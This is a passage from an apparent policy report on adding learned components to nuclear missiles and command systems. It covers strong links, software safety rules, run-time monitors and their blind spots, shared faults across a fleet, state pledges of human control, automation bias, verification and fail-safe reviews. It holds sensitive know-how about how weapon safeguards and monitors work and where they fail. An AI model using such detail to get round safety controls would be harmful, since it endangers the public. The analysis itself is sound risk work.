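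The barriers that prevent accidental detonation must still let a genuine order through. In modern American warheads, this is the job of two switches called strong links, one for human intent and one for the expected flight path. Each responds only to its own unique signal, and a wrong signal locks it in its safe position. Hoover's *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons* describes the purpose of such a signal as communicating the intent to detonate unambiguously, in a form that accidents are highly unlikely to imitate. Warheads also have weak links, which are parts needed for detonation that fail early in a fire or crash. The weak link fails before the strong link can, so the weapon stays safe without human action.

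Unique signals protect well against a network that malfunctions and sends out nonsense, but they would protect less well against software that held a copy of the signal. The Department of the Air Force therefore forbids software to store the prearm signal in usable form, or to assemble it without an operator's action. It also forbids software to repair a damaged prearm signal or authorisation code, unless the software uses exact mathematical error correction. This would rule out using machine learning for the repair. Networks are good at cleaning up noisy data, but one that picked the nearest valid code could turn noise into a valid prearm signal or authorisation code.

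A permissive action link blocks arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Minuteman has an enable device with a similar role, and its crews need a code from outside the launch centre. These locks mainly defend against unauthorised people, though they would also stop unauthorised software. Once the genuine code has arrived, they do not protect against a component that fails later.

### Two actions to launch and one to stop

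Before software sends the final command to launch or release a weapon, it must receive two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident. It may send that command automatically if people gave the required consents earlier in the sequence. Cancelling takes only one action, and the software must treat an unrecoverable failure as a cancellation. The Department of the Air Force also warns designers against systems that go ahead unless a person intervenes. None of these rules can ensure that people are right to trust what their screens show.

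Software must give safing commands priority over everything else, so that a cancellation doesn't get stuck behind other messages. It must also try to send a safing command after a failure, even if the weapon is about to lose power. A ground-launched missile system may not treat the absence of an "arm" signal as a "safe" signal, so safing needs its own positive command.

Every processor that runs nuclear critical software must also have a hardware watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm if the program stalls. The software then shuts down in a controlled way and returns to a safe state. Watchdogs are good at catching crashed programs, but they would do little about a neural network's characteristic failures. A network with fixed weights performs the same number of multiplications whether or not it identifies the stars correctly, so it finishes on time and the watchdog raises no alarm.

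The Department of the Air Force also suggests placing a small device between the main processor and the critical functions, with the sole job of monitoring for a "keep alive" message. If the message stops for a set time, the device deactivates all the critical functions. If an operator withdraws consent to prearm but the main program has crashed and can't relay the withdrawal, the device still makes the weapon safe because the messages have stopped. Engineers can check such a small device thoroughly, which reduces how much they have to prove about the operating system and drivers.

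This would work with a learned component only if conventional software decided when to send the message, because a network that was confidently wrong would go on sending it.

The Department of the Air Force maintains that none of its software requirements will make a weapon less reliable. That is hard to believe when a device disables the weapon whenever it receives no signal, because a broken wire can also stop the signal. People writing safety rules can reasonably treat a lost launch signal as a reliability problem, but someone still has to weigh reliability against safety. The Department of Defense (1996) forbids making a decision about safety, security, survivability or use control without considering its effect on the other three.

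### Run-time monitors in aviation

Aviation engineers have extended the idea of a small supervising device with the run-time monitor, which watches a complex component and switches to a simpler backup when a monitored value goes outside set limits. The keep-alive device detects only whether messages arrive, while a run-time monitor can also check their contents.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a run-time assurance architecture for an aircraft that steers along the taxiway using a network's reading of camera images. Conventional algorithms look for inconsistent outputs and check whether the aircraft is still on the pavement. Collins Aerospace also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor that is simpler to verify than the component it guards. They probably can for the star model, since comparing two positions takes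 a few lines of code. The program that looks for intruders at a silo is probably too hard to monitor this way, because a monitor that recognised every missed intruder would itself be a better intruder detector.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has flown on a modified F-16. The monitor repeatedly predicts how close the aircraft would come to a limit if it began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The pilot has full control far from any limit, but as the aircraft nears one, the monitor mixes in more and more of the backup manoeuvre.

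The pilot tried to break the limits during five flights in September 2024, and the monitor passed all 14 test points. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and dive through the floor. It also turned the aircraft away from a virtual fence while the pilot kept trying to bank towards it. In a test that limited the load on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g, the measured load overshot by fractions of a g because the aircraft takes a moment to respond to a command.

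These flights are good evidence that a supervisor can contain deliberately bad commands. No neural network flew the aircraft, but this kind of monitor doesn't depend on how the commands arise, so the small number of tests is the bigger limitation. Even if the 14 test points had been independent and typical of real use, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 percent.

A missile also differs from the F-16 in two ways that make monitoring harder. The F-16's monitor could use separate measurements of height and position, but a missile's monitor would have to check a position that the star model helped to produce. The F-16 could also always turn away and keep flying level, while the missile has no equivalent safe manoeuvre and can only fall back on a less accurate estimate of its position.

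### A monitor around the star model

The missile would have to keep a second position estimate that uses the inertial instruments alone. Call this x_I, and call the estimate with the star correction x_S. The monitor accepts the correction only if

|x_S − x_I| ≤ L,

where L is a limit chosen in advance. Otherwise it rejects the correction as an outlier and the missile falls back on x_I. If the inertial estimate is wrong by at most D, an accepted position can be wrong by at most D + L, whatever the network does. Engineers can prove this without knowing anything about the network's parameters.

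The limit, L, has to apply to the total correction. If the monitor checked each of ten corrections separately, ten errors in the same direction could add up to 10L without triggering it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that inertial drift follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 metres and the star model works perfectly. A limit of 200 metres would reject a correct answer on 4.6 percent of flights, and a limit of 300 metres on 0.27 percent. These flights have the most drift, so they most need the correction. A looser limit accepts more of these correct answers but also accepts larger mistakes.

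Other monitors could examine the image before the model does. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a network that finds runways in pictures taken during landing:

- The first checks that the aircraft is where the network is supposed to work.
- Another compares simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images.
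- The last looks inside the network for patterns of activity unlike those that accompany correct answers.

A star camera could have equivalents of all three, but each would have drawbacks. If four separate image tests each discarded 1 percent of ordinary images, the missile could lose up to 4 percent of them. Written operating conditions can also match the data poorly. When Dario and colleagues checked the standard training set for their task, only about 64 percent of the images met the conditions. Networks also sometimes fail on images that look ordinary, and no check of the image alone would catch those failures.

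A small consistent error is the hardest fault to detect. Suppose the camera's mounting has bent slightly, so that every star correction is wrong by 80 metres in the same direction, which is well inside the limit. Averaging a hundred images wouldn't help, because averaging reduces random errors but not constant ones. The navigation software might even lower its estimate of the error, since the corrections would be consistent with each other.

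*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why checking an image for consistency can miss large errors. In the system it studies, a network finds the corners of a runway and conventional software works out which aircraft position fits them best. Any remaining mismatch suggests a mistake. But if the wrong corners fit another position exactly, there is no mismatch, however large the error. Star images have the same problem, because a pattern that has shifted as a whole fits a slightly different camera direction perfectly.

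Bruvik and colleagues therefore calculate a protection level, a bound on the error that allows for faults the check has missed:

protection level = g × r + k × σ.

Here r is the largest mismatch that the check might plausibly miss, and g is the largest position error that a hidden fault can cause per unit of mismatch. The typical position error from ordinary measurement noise is σ, and k grows as the acceptable risk shrinks. If the protection level exceeds the safe limit, the aircraft switches to other instruments, much as the missile would fall back on inertial navigation.

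The bound is only as reliable as its assumptions about faults. Satellite navigation has long records of how often satellites fail, but nobody has equivalent records for neural networks. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner goes wrong independently and with the same probability, but in a star image, one patch of glare could spoil several stars together. With only four corners, the method can handle just one faulty corner when it estimates both position and orientation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), an earlier experiment, tried a consistency check on predictions deliberately misplaced by 184 metres. A test with such a large artificial fault gives little evidence of how well the check would find small natural ones.

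The 80-metre error might make a warhead miss a hardened target such as a silo, but it would not send the warhead to the wrong city. A good monitor can therefore limit a possible disaster to a loss of accuracy. This is useful provided that the inertial estimate is good enough to use alone, but if it is, there is less reason to add the star model.

### Wrong targets and weapons that don't work

Before launch, doing nothing is safe, and nearly all the safeguards can rely on that. The Department of the Air Force's limits on faults and failures in force in 2023 reflect how much protection this allows.

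| Fault | Chance must be below | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent programmed launch | 1 in a trillion | Per missile, over the system's lifetime |
| Accidental ignition of the rocket motors | 1 in 10 million | Per missile, over the system's lifetime |
| Inadvertent prearm signals | 1 in a million | Per delivery vehicle, over the system's lifetime |
| Arming and fuzing failure after an ICBM's launch but before it releases its warhead | 1 in 10,000 | Per prearmed weapon |
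| Wrongly validated navigation | 1 in 1,000 | Per missile |

The limit for wrongly validated navigation is a billion times looser than the limit for an inadvertent programmed launch. The real gap is smaller, because the launch limit covers decades of waiting in a silo, while a navigation error matters only after launch. But a learned navigation component would still operate where the protection is weakest.

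Once a missile is in flight, it has already passed most of the safeguards. The crew has entered the codes and given its consent, which nobody can withdraw. The strong link for the flight path still has to open, and the Department of Defense describes it as disabling a weapon that departs from its predictable trajectory. Its example is a missile that leaves the atmosphere and comes back. A missile headed for the wrong target might go through much the same sequence, so this strong link probably can't be relied on to detect the error. The remaining safeguard is navigation validation, but the Air Force's rule on it refers to "guided" missiles without naming ballistic ones.

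Designers could in principle let the Air Force destroy a missile in flight, as it can during tests. This would help if somebody noticed an error within half an hour of launch. But an enemy who imitated the destruct signal could destroy the whole force on its way to its targets.

Safeguards that block a weapon do nothing for the "always" half of surety, the requirement that a missile carry out a genuine order. Adding more of them would make the missile more likely to fail to do so.

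### Does redundancy cover the rest?

A defender of learned components could reply that no plan depends on a single missile. The United States has 400 Minuteman III missiles, as well as submarines and bombers, and planners can assign two missiles to an important target. If each missile fails 5 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both will fail 0.25 percent of the time.

The calculation breaks down if the missiles share a fault. Suppose that a share c of each missile's failures comes from a cause that disables every missile at once. With a failure rate of p, the chance that all n missiles fail is roughly

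cp + ((1 − c)p)ⁿ.

If p is 5 percent and c is one tenth, two missiles both fail 0.7 percent of the time, and three all fail 0.5 percent of the time. Adding more missiles never brings the figure below 0.5 percent.

A frozen model is a likely source of faults that affect many missiles at once. Every copy of the model is identical, whereas gyroscopes from the same factory differ slightly and age differently. Missiles launched within a few minutes of each other would also face similar conditions, such as the same position of the Sun, so an image that caused an error in one copy could cause it in hundreds. Conventional software has the same weakness (on Ariane 5, the backup unit failed in the same way as the main one), but a reviewer has a better chance of finding the fault beforehand. Warheads typically have two different strong links, so that if a flaw makes one fail, the other still protects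 the weapon. A fleet in which every missile carries the same model has no comparable independence.

Extra missiles make the wrong-target problem worse. If every missile only just met the limit of one wrong validation in 1,000, and the faults were independent, the chance of at least one among 400 missiles would be

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

A misplaced explosion might add little to the destruction in an all-out nuclear war, but in a limited strike it could hit an uninvolved country, and firing a second missile would not undo that harm.

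The Air Force could reduce the shared risk by giving the star model to only part of the fleet and leaving conventional navigation in the rest. It could also introduce each retrained version gradually, so that one bad update never reached every missile. Both measures would require it to certify and maintain more than one configuration and divide about three test flights a year among them.

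## Does a promise of human control cover embedded AI?

Governments have answered worries about AI in nuclear forces mainly by promising that humans will stay in control. Most of these promises concern the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so a state could keep them and still put a neural network in its missiles.

### What states have promised

The United States, Britain and France have made the broadest promise of human control of any nuclear-armed states. They set it out in a 2022 paper for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and repeated it at the United Nations in October 2025. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, commits them to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warnings and intelligence that reach a leader, and "executing" covers what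 happens after the order. But each government can decide which actions are "critical".

The United States and China promised less in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary included the same point. India's position is equally narrow. Its delegate told the UN in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable* reports.

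Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In the same interview, he limited the agreement to "major" military operations. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries ensure AI "remains under human control". No written statement from the talks includes the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders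 agree on human control of military SI*.

None of these versions of the agreement mentions nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording is also weaker than the 2024 statement, because someone who merely passes on a machine's decision is still "involved" in it.

Russia took no part in any of these statements. It also voted against the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, a non-binding text that the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own.

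The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state supported the text. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*.

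A vote against the resolution doesn't show that a government wants machines to decide. When the United States, Britain and France explained why they had not supported the resolution, they repeated their own pledge of human control and complained that the text undervalued the benefits of AI. So Russia's vote is poor evidence of its intentions. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. Published accounts disagree about how much of it was automatic, but many describe a small crew who would still have had to act. A government could call that human control, because leaders would switch the system on and a crew would complete the launch.

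Other international texts constrain the nuclear-armed states even less. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control and specifically mentioned early warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). Five of the nine belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its review conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The conference therefore produced no agreed text that could have set a rule on AI.

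American law comes closest to covering the parts of a weapon. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether through the way weapon systems function, the validation of orders, or the requirement for positive human action to carry out the President's decisions. This statement of policy sets no test that a component must pass. A 2023 bill would have gone further on launch decisions by banning federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human accountability and judgement in military AI. Neither had passed by late November.

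### Three models under the same words

Suppose a country uses three learned components. The first ranks possible missile attacks for the staff of a warning centre. The second is the hypothetical star model, which helps a missile correct its position in flight. The third labels launch equipment healthy or faulty based on its signals during routine tests. The table gives an unofficial reading of whether each promise applies to them.

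| Promise | Warning model | Star model | Equipment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| US–China statement, 2024 | No | No | No |
| Bessent's account of Shenzhen | Arguable | No | No |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Probably not | Depends on the equipment |
| US policy in the 2025 defence act | Arguable | Yes, if it affects a safeguard | Yes, if it affects a safeguard |

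If the warning model wrongly ranks a satellite launch as the most probable attack, and the President believes it and orders a strike, the 2024 statement is still satisfied because a human made the decision. The American, British and French pledge covers more, because ranking warnings is plainly part of informing a decision. But it doesn't specify what "control and involvement" would mean in practice, so having one officer press a button to confirm might be enough to satisfy it.

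The star model operates while the missile carries out the order, so the word "executing" could cover it. But nobody can control a ballistic missile after launch, so a strict reading would also forbid conventional guidance computers, and the three governments can't have meant that. They could reasonably reply that people exercise control beforehand, by choosing the target and ordering the launch. On that reading, the star model satisfies the pledge no matter how often it is wrong. The UN resolution probably doesn't cover the model, because a missile's guidance is not normally part of the system that commands the missile.

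The equipment model could pass a faulty part months before any crisis. Because of that part, the launch centre might later lose a genuine order, or fail to send a command that makes the missile safe, even though officers would still turn the keys themselves. The UN resolution may or may not apply, depending on whether the faulty part counts as command equipment or as part of the missile.

Redefining which systems need oversight doesn't automatically solve this problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that labels such as "human in the loop" obscure how military AI behaves, since a system that only advises can still shape a lethal decision. They propose stricter oversight for any system that relies on machine learning, has the risks characteristic of it, and contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force. The warning model would qualify even with a human in charge. The star model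 and the equipment model probably would not, because neither advises on whether or whom to attack.

A government that wanted its promise to cover parts like these two would have to include how it approves them. It could promise, for example, that no learned component will affect a critical signal until people independent of its developer have certified it. Human control in the moment is the wrong requirement here, because no one could usefully supervise the star model in flight.

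None of the pledges bans AI outright, and a ban would be hard to define. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) notes that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty already use older techniques that count as AI in their command systems. It treats modern deep learning as a different and larger problem. A pledge that refers to "AI" without defining it lets each government call its own system ordinary automation.

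### When the human relies on the machine

Even where a pledge applies, keeping a person in charge may not be enough. Isabelle Williams argues this in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), calling questions of human control "insufficient". AI is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, which affect how leaders detect a threat, interpret a warning and judge an enemy's intentions. If leaders depend on AI-produced assessments, or need AI to keep up with events it has sped up, it is unclear what their control consists of.

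Williams gives no experimental evidence, and her examples of AI use are mostly from conventional wars such as those in Ukraine and Iran. But her argument depends on people deferring to machines, not on AI already being in nuclear warning systems. Psychologists have studied this deference for decades as automation bias. The term covers both following a machine's wrong advice despite other evidence and missing a problem because the machine didn't report it.

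In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges could not. When the aid failed to report an event, these students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, the students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

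Experts make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent in the least experienced group and 46 percent in the most experienced.

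These percentages don't transfer to a missile warning centre. The students had nothing at stake, and each radiologist worked alone with one scan. Warning officers work in teams, compare several sensors and know how terrible a false alarm could be. In the American false alert of June 1980, the staff doubted their displays within minutes. However, the experiments show that neither expertise nor contradictory evidence reliably stops people from following a machine. Warning officers would also have much less time than a radiologist.

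### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect a real attack to begin with so few missiles and did not trust the new satellite system. Ground radars did not confirm the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

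The Petrov case suggests that a person can catch a computer's false alarm if he has a reason for doubt that didn't come from the computer. Petrov's reason was his idea of what an attack would look like. The case doesn't prove that a human must stay in charge, though people often cite it as proof. Another officer with the same screens might have reported an attack, and even that might not have started a war, because the report would have gone to senior commanders who could also have questioned it. Much of the story also comes from Petrov's own later interviews.

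A modern warning model might have made it harder for Petrov to keep doubting the alarm. The 1983 system reported launches with high confidence, but he knew it was crude. Staff would have trusted a model more after it had correctly classified thousands of harmless events, and they would have had less practice in disagreeing with it. The model could also have mistaken the same reflected sunlight for missile launches if its training data left out that angle of the Sun.

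### Can AI give leaders more time?

The best reply to Williams is that AI could give people better information and so more time to think. Agahi describes several ways this could happen. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning software for the US Space Force that assesses whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, to reduce false tracks. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also detect unusual sensor readings that suggest broken equipment, which might have helped in 1980. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also plans technology to find connections that analysts miss between satellite, radar and intelligence data.

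Suppose a president has ten minutes before it is too late to launch, and staff need five of them to assess the warning. If a model cuts the assessment to two minutes, the president has eight minutes to decide instead of five.

But the value of the three minutes depends on how they are saved. If staff save them by not looking at the sensor reports themselves, the President has more time but less independent evidence. If the model has already removed irrelevant tracks, so that staff can properly examine the one that remains, the President has more time and better evidence. However, a model that filters out harmless objects might also filter out a missile. The United States can probably tolerate this risk better than a false report of an attack, since its submarines at sea could still retaliate after a surprise strike. A country with all its missiles in known silos might judge differently.

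Commanders may also use up the time AI saves by adding more options to the briefing or coming to expect an answer sooner. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. Liao warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. If one side decides faster, the other may feel it has to as well, and neither president would gain the extra three minutes.

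More information doesn't always lead to better judgement. Agahi notes that a model may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. For example, it might identify the missile but have no record that the other country had announced a test. Agahi also cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Officers facing an incoming missile would have far less time to check than people planning an air strike.

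The reply therefore holds for AI that sorts and checks data, but it is much weaker for AI that judges whether an attack is under way, because nobody can test that judgment against examples of real attacks.

### Keeping people able to disagree

Petrov's case and the experiments suggest that a warning centre should be designed so that its staff have both the evidence and the habit of disagreeing with the model. The most important safeguard is evidence that no AI has processed. A little probability shows why. When an alarm sounds, the odds that an attack is real become

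new odds = old odds × (chance of the alarm in an attack ÷ chance of the alarm otherwise).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ambiguous event in a million is a real attack, and that each source of warning detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a real attack by 990. The chance of a real attack is only 0.1 percent after one alarm, about 50 percent after two, and 99.9 percent after three.

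If a model processes both the radar and the satellite data and makes the same mistake with each, the second alarm adds no information. The chance of a real attack is still 0.1 percent, but it looks like 50 percent. At least one source should therefore reach the commander by a route that bypasses the model, such as a voice call from a radar site whose crew have read their own instruments. It would also help if those crews gave their opinion before seeing the model's ranking. These steps take time, perhaps all the time the model saved, but a commander who skips them has no independent check.

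Commanders also need to see how uncertain the model's output is. A single figure such as "attack, 87 percent" would probably do more harm than good. The satellite experiment by Chenni and colleagues showed that stated confidence can become much too high when conditions change. The display should give narrower, testable findings, such as how closely an object's speed matches that of a missile. It should also show which sensors disagree and allow "can't tell" as a result. A conflict between radar and satellites would be the most useful fact for a president to know, so the display should not hide it, even if critics object that a president with ten minutes needs a simple answer.

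Labels on AI output become important once a report has passed through several offices. Suppose a model drafts a paragraph about enemy submarines, an analyst edits it, and a briefer reads it to the President along with a warning from the same model. The President could easily mistake the two for independent sources. A label that stays with the information would show that both came from one model. The label would have to name the model and the data behind its answer, because people will soon stop noticing labels if every document says only "AI-assisted".

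Finally, crews need to practise without the AI. They must still be able to do a warning model's work if it fails during a crisis or if officers decide to ignore it. They should also practise with a model that is sometimes wrong, so that trainers can measure how often they notice. This takes many exercises, because a crew that caught the error in 30 out of 30 independent exercises could still have a true miss rate of almost one in ten, at 95 percent confidence. Crews who expect a planted error may also be more alert than they would be on an ordinary night.

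Such exercises must run on separate equipment. On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays of American command posts and caused a real alert. NORAD later built a separate centre for testing. Feeding false model outputs into a live warning system to keep its staff attentive would risk repeating the accident.

These safeguards would not help with the star model. They matter somewhat more for the equipment model, because a technician who trusts it too much may rush the conventional test that should catch its mistakes.

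### Could rivals check each other's promises?

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Both sides could understand the measurement without trusting each other. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because nobody can yet examine a network and produce evidence about its behaviour that all experts would accept.

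A missile's software is also much easier to hide than the missile. A Minuteman III weighs about 36 tonnes, while a network with a million parameters takes up about four megabytes. A country could remove the network before an inspection and reinstall it hours later. Inspectors who found conventional software in one missile would learn little about the others.

Cryptography could help with part of this problem. A country could declare a hash of its missile software, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Inspectors could later calculate the hash of the software in a missile and compare the two, without reading the software. But they would need access to the missile's memory and a device they trusted to read it. No government is likely to grant this access, because it could help an enemy find weaknesses or learn about targets. A matching hash would also prove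 only that the file was the one declared, and that file might contain a learned component.

There is no existing inspection scheme to build on either. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz suggest confidence-building measures instead, which reduce risk through openness rather than agreed limits. For example, governments could explain which actions they regard as "critical", describe how they certify learned components, and let foreign observers watch a crew handle a simulated warning without AI. Such a demonstration would show that the crew can work without AI, but not that it normally does. The UN resolution encourages nuclear-armed states to provide some of this openness by reporting on how they put their policies into practice, "without prejudice to national security".

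An unverified promise is more credible when a country would gain little by breaking it. An unreliable star model mainly hurts the country that owns it, because its missiles miss, so rivals can put some trust in that country's declaration that it tests such components properly. But a government that fears a surprise attack might see an advantage in a system that launches without waiting for a human. Promises about the decision to launch therefore need verification the most, and other countries can't currently verify them by inspecting software.

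## Who should do the vetting, and in what order?

Since rivals can't inspect each other's missile software, each nuclear-armed state has to vet its own. The main public proposals for doing this focus more on command systems than on missiles, but a missile programme could borrow from all of them.

### A common set of tests

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that five bodies jointly write standard guidance for assessing AI in NC3 and in the care of the warhead stockpile. Strategic Command knows how the systems work in practice, and the NNSA knows the warheads and already tests commercial AI models for nuclear risks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has experience attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. Two Pentagon policy offices would check the guidance against modernisation plans and international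 commitments.

The tests would measure how often a model confidently states something false, using data from the job it is meant to do. Operators would take part while tired, distracted or under pressure, because they may then rely on a model too much. Red teams, which play the enemy, would attack the model and its operators. The Federation wants stricter oversight where a failure could escalate a crisis than where a model only helps scientists study ageing warheads.

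Strategic Command would then apply the guidance with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. This is the weakest part of the plan, because neither is independent in the way the Air Force expects a verification organisation to be. Strategic Command would be judging tools it wants to use, and the AI office's job includes speeding up the adoption of AI.

The Federation also wants DARPA and the AI office to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the Department of Defense and the NNSA settle disagreements about the stockpile. No current member is there to represent AI expertise. Adding DARPA and the AI office to a subcommittee would be easy because it wouldn't require a new law.

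### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of nuclear systems for risks of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct such reviews and to cover AI in them. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* points out that the reviews need no treaty, because each state examines only its own forces.

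The precedent is an American committee chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, which reported in 1992. It took briefings from experts outside government, used red teams and considered dissenting views, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits the committee with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. The best-documented result is that the Navy added coded locks to its missile submarines by 1996 or 1997. Much of the committee's report is still secret, including most of its recommendations on command systems.

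Congress ordered a new, similar review in the defence authorisation act for 2022. The review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. Little else about it is public, so outsiders can't tell whether it examined machine learning components.

Williams, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that testers can adequately validate new technology. This applies more to an AI agent in a command centre than to a frozen star model, which stays the same after its tests. But a review of the whole system could find problems that the certification of single components misses, such as two exemptions that together let a neural network into a missile unexamined, or radar and satellite warning systems that both rely on one model. The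 Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly calls on leaders to demand an examination of AI risks in every part of the nuclear decision process.

Thirty-two years passed between the two American reviews, which is far too long for a technology that changes every few months. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* recommends outside scientists and private-sector experts, suitable access to classified information, and oversight by Congress. A fixed interval between reviews, perhaps five years, would be a sensible addition.

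### A number for acceptable risk

Neither proposal specifies how much risk is too much. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) want states to set a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch and then show that their command systems, with or without AI, stay below it. They give one in 10 million a year as an example.

The idea comes from civil nuclear power. American regulators once prescribed particular safety features without calculating how likely each accident was. A 1975 study began to quantify these risks, and in 1986 the regulator set a goal that a reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a large radioactive release. Saltini and Pan repeat the regulator's example of a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which lets the skydiver choose between a ripcord and an automatic device.

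To estimate the risk, analysts draw an event tree. They start with something going wrong and multiply the chances that each safeguard then fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model produces a false report of an attack once in ten years. Backup systems fail to correct it one time in 100, staff miss it one time in 100, and leaders respond by launching one time in 1,000. The yearly risk is

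0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million, which is well below the example limit. Now suppose that the staff have come to trust the model and accept half of its uncorrected false reports. The risk rises to one in 2 million, five times the limit, although the model itself is no worse.

The event tree is useful because it shows which safeguard matters, but nobody has good data for several of its branches. Saltini and Pan admit that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that countries may not be able to calculate the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own.

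Their limit also covers only part of the problem for a missile. If a star model sends a missile to the wrong place after a genuine order, that is not an accidental launch, so the model needs a separate limit on silent errors. The Air Force's rule on false navigation validation is a starting point for that limit. Failures to carry out a genuine order need a limit too, or designers could meet the safety targets by building missiles that rarely work.

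### A sequence of checks for one component

A programme office that wants to add one learned component needs a narrower procedure than any of these. It should put cheap paper checks before expensive tests, so that a poor proposal fails early. In the table, "synthesis" marks an unofficial suggestion based on how learned components fail and how little one can learn from testing.

| Check | Basis | Evidence that fails the component |
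|---|---|---|
| 1. Need | Synthesis | Conventional software meets the requirement |
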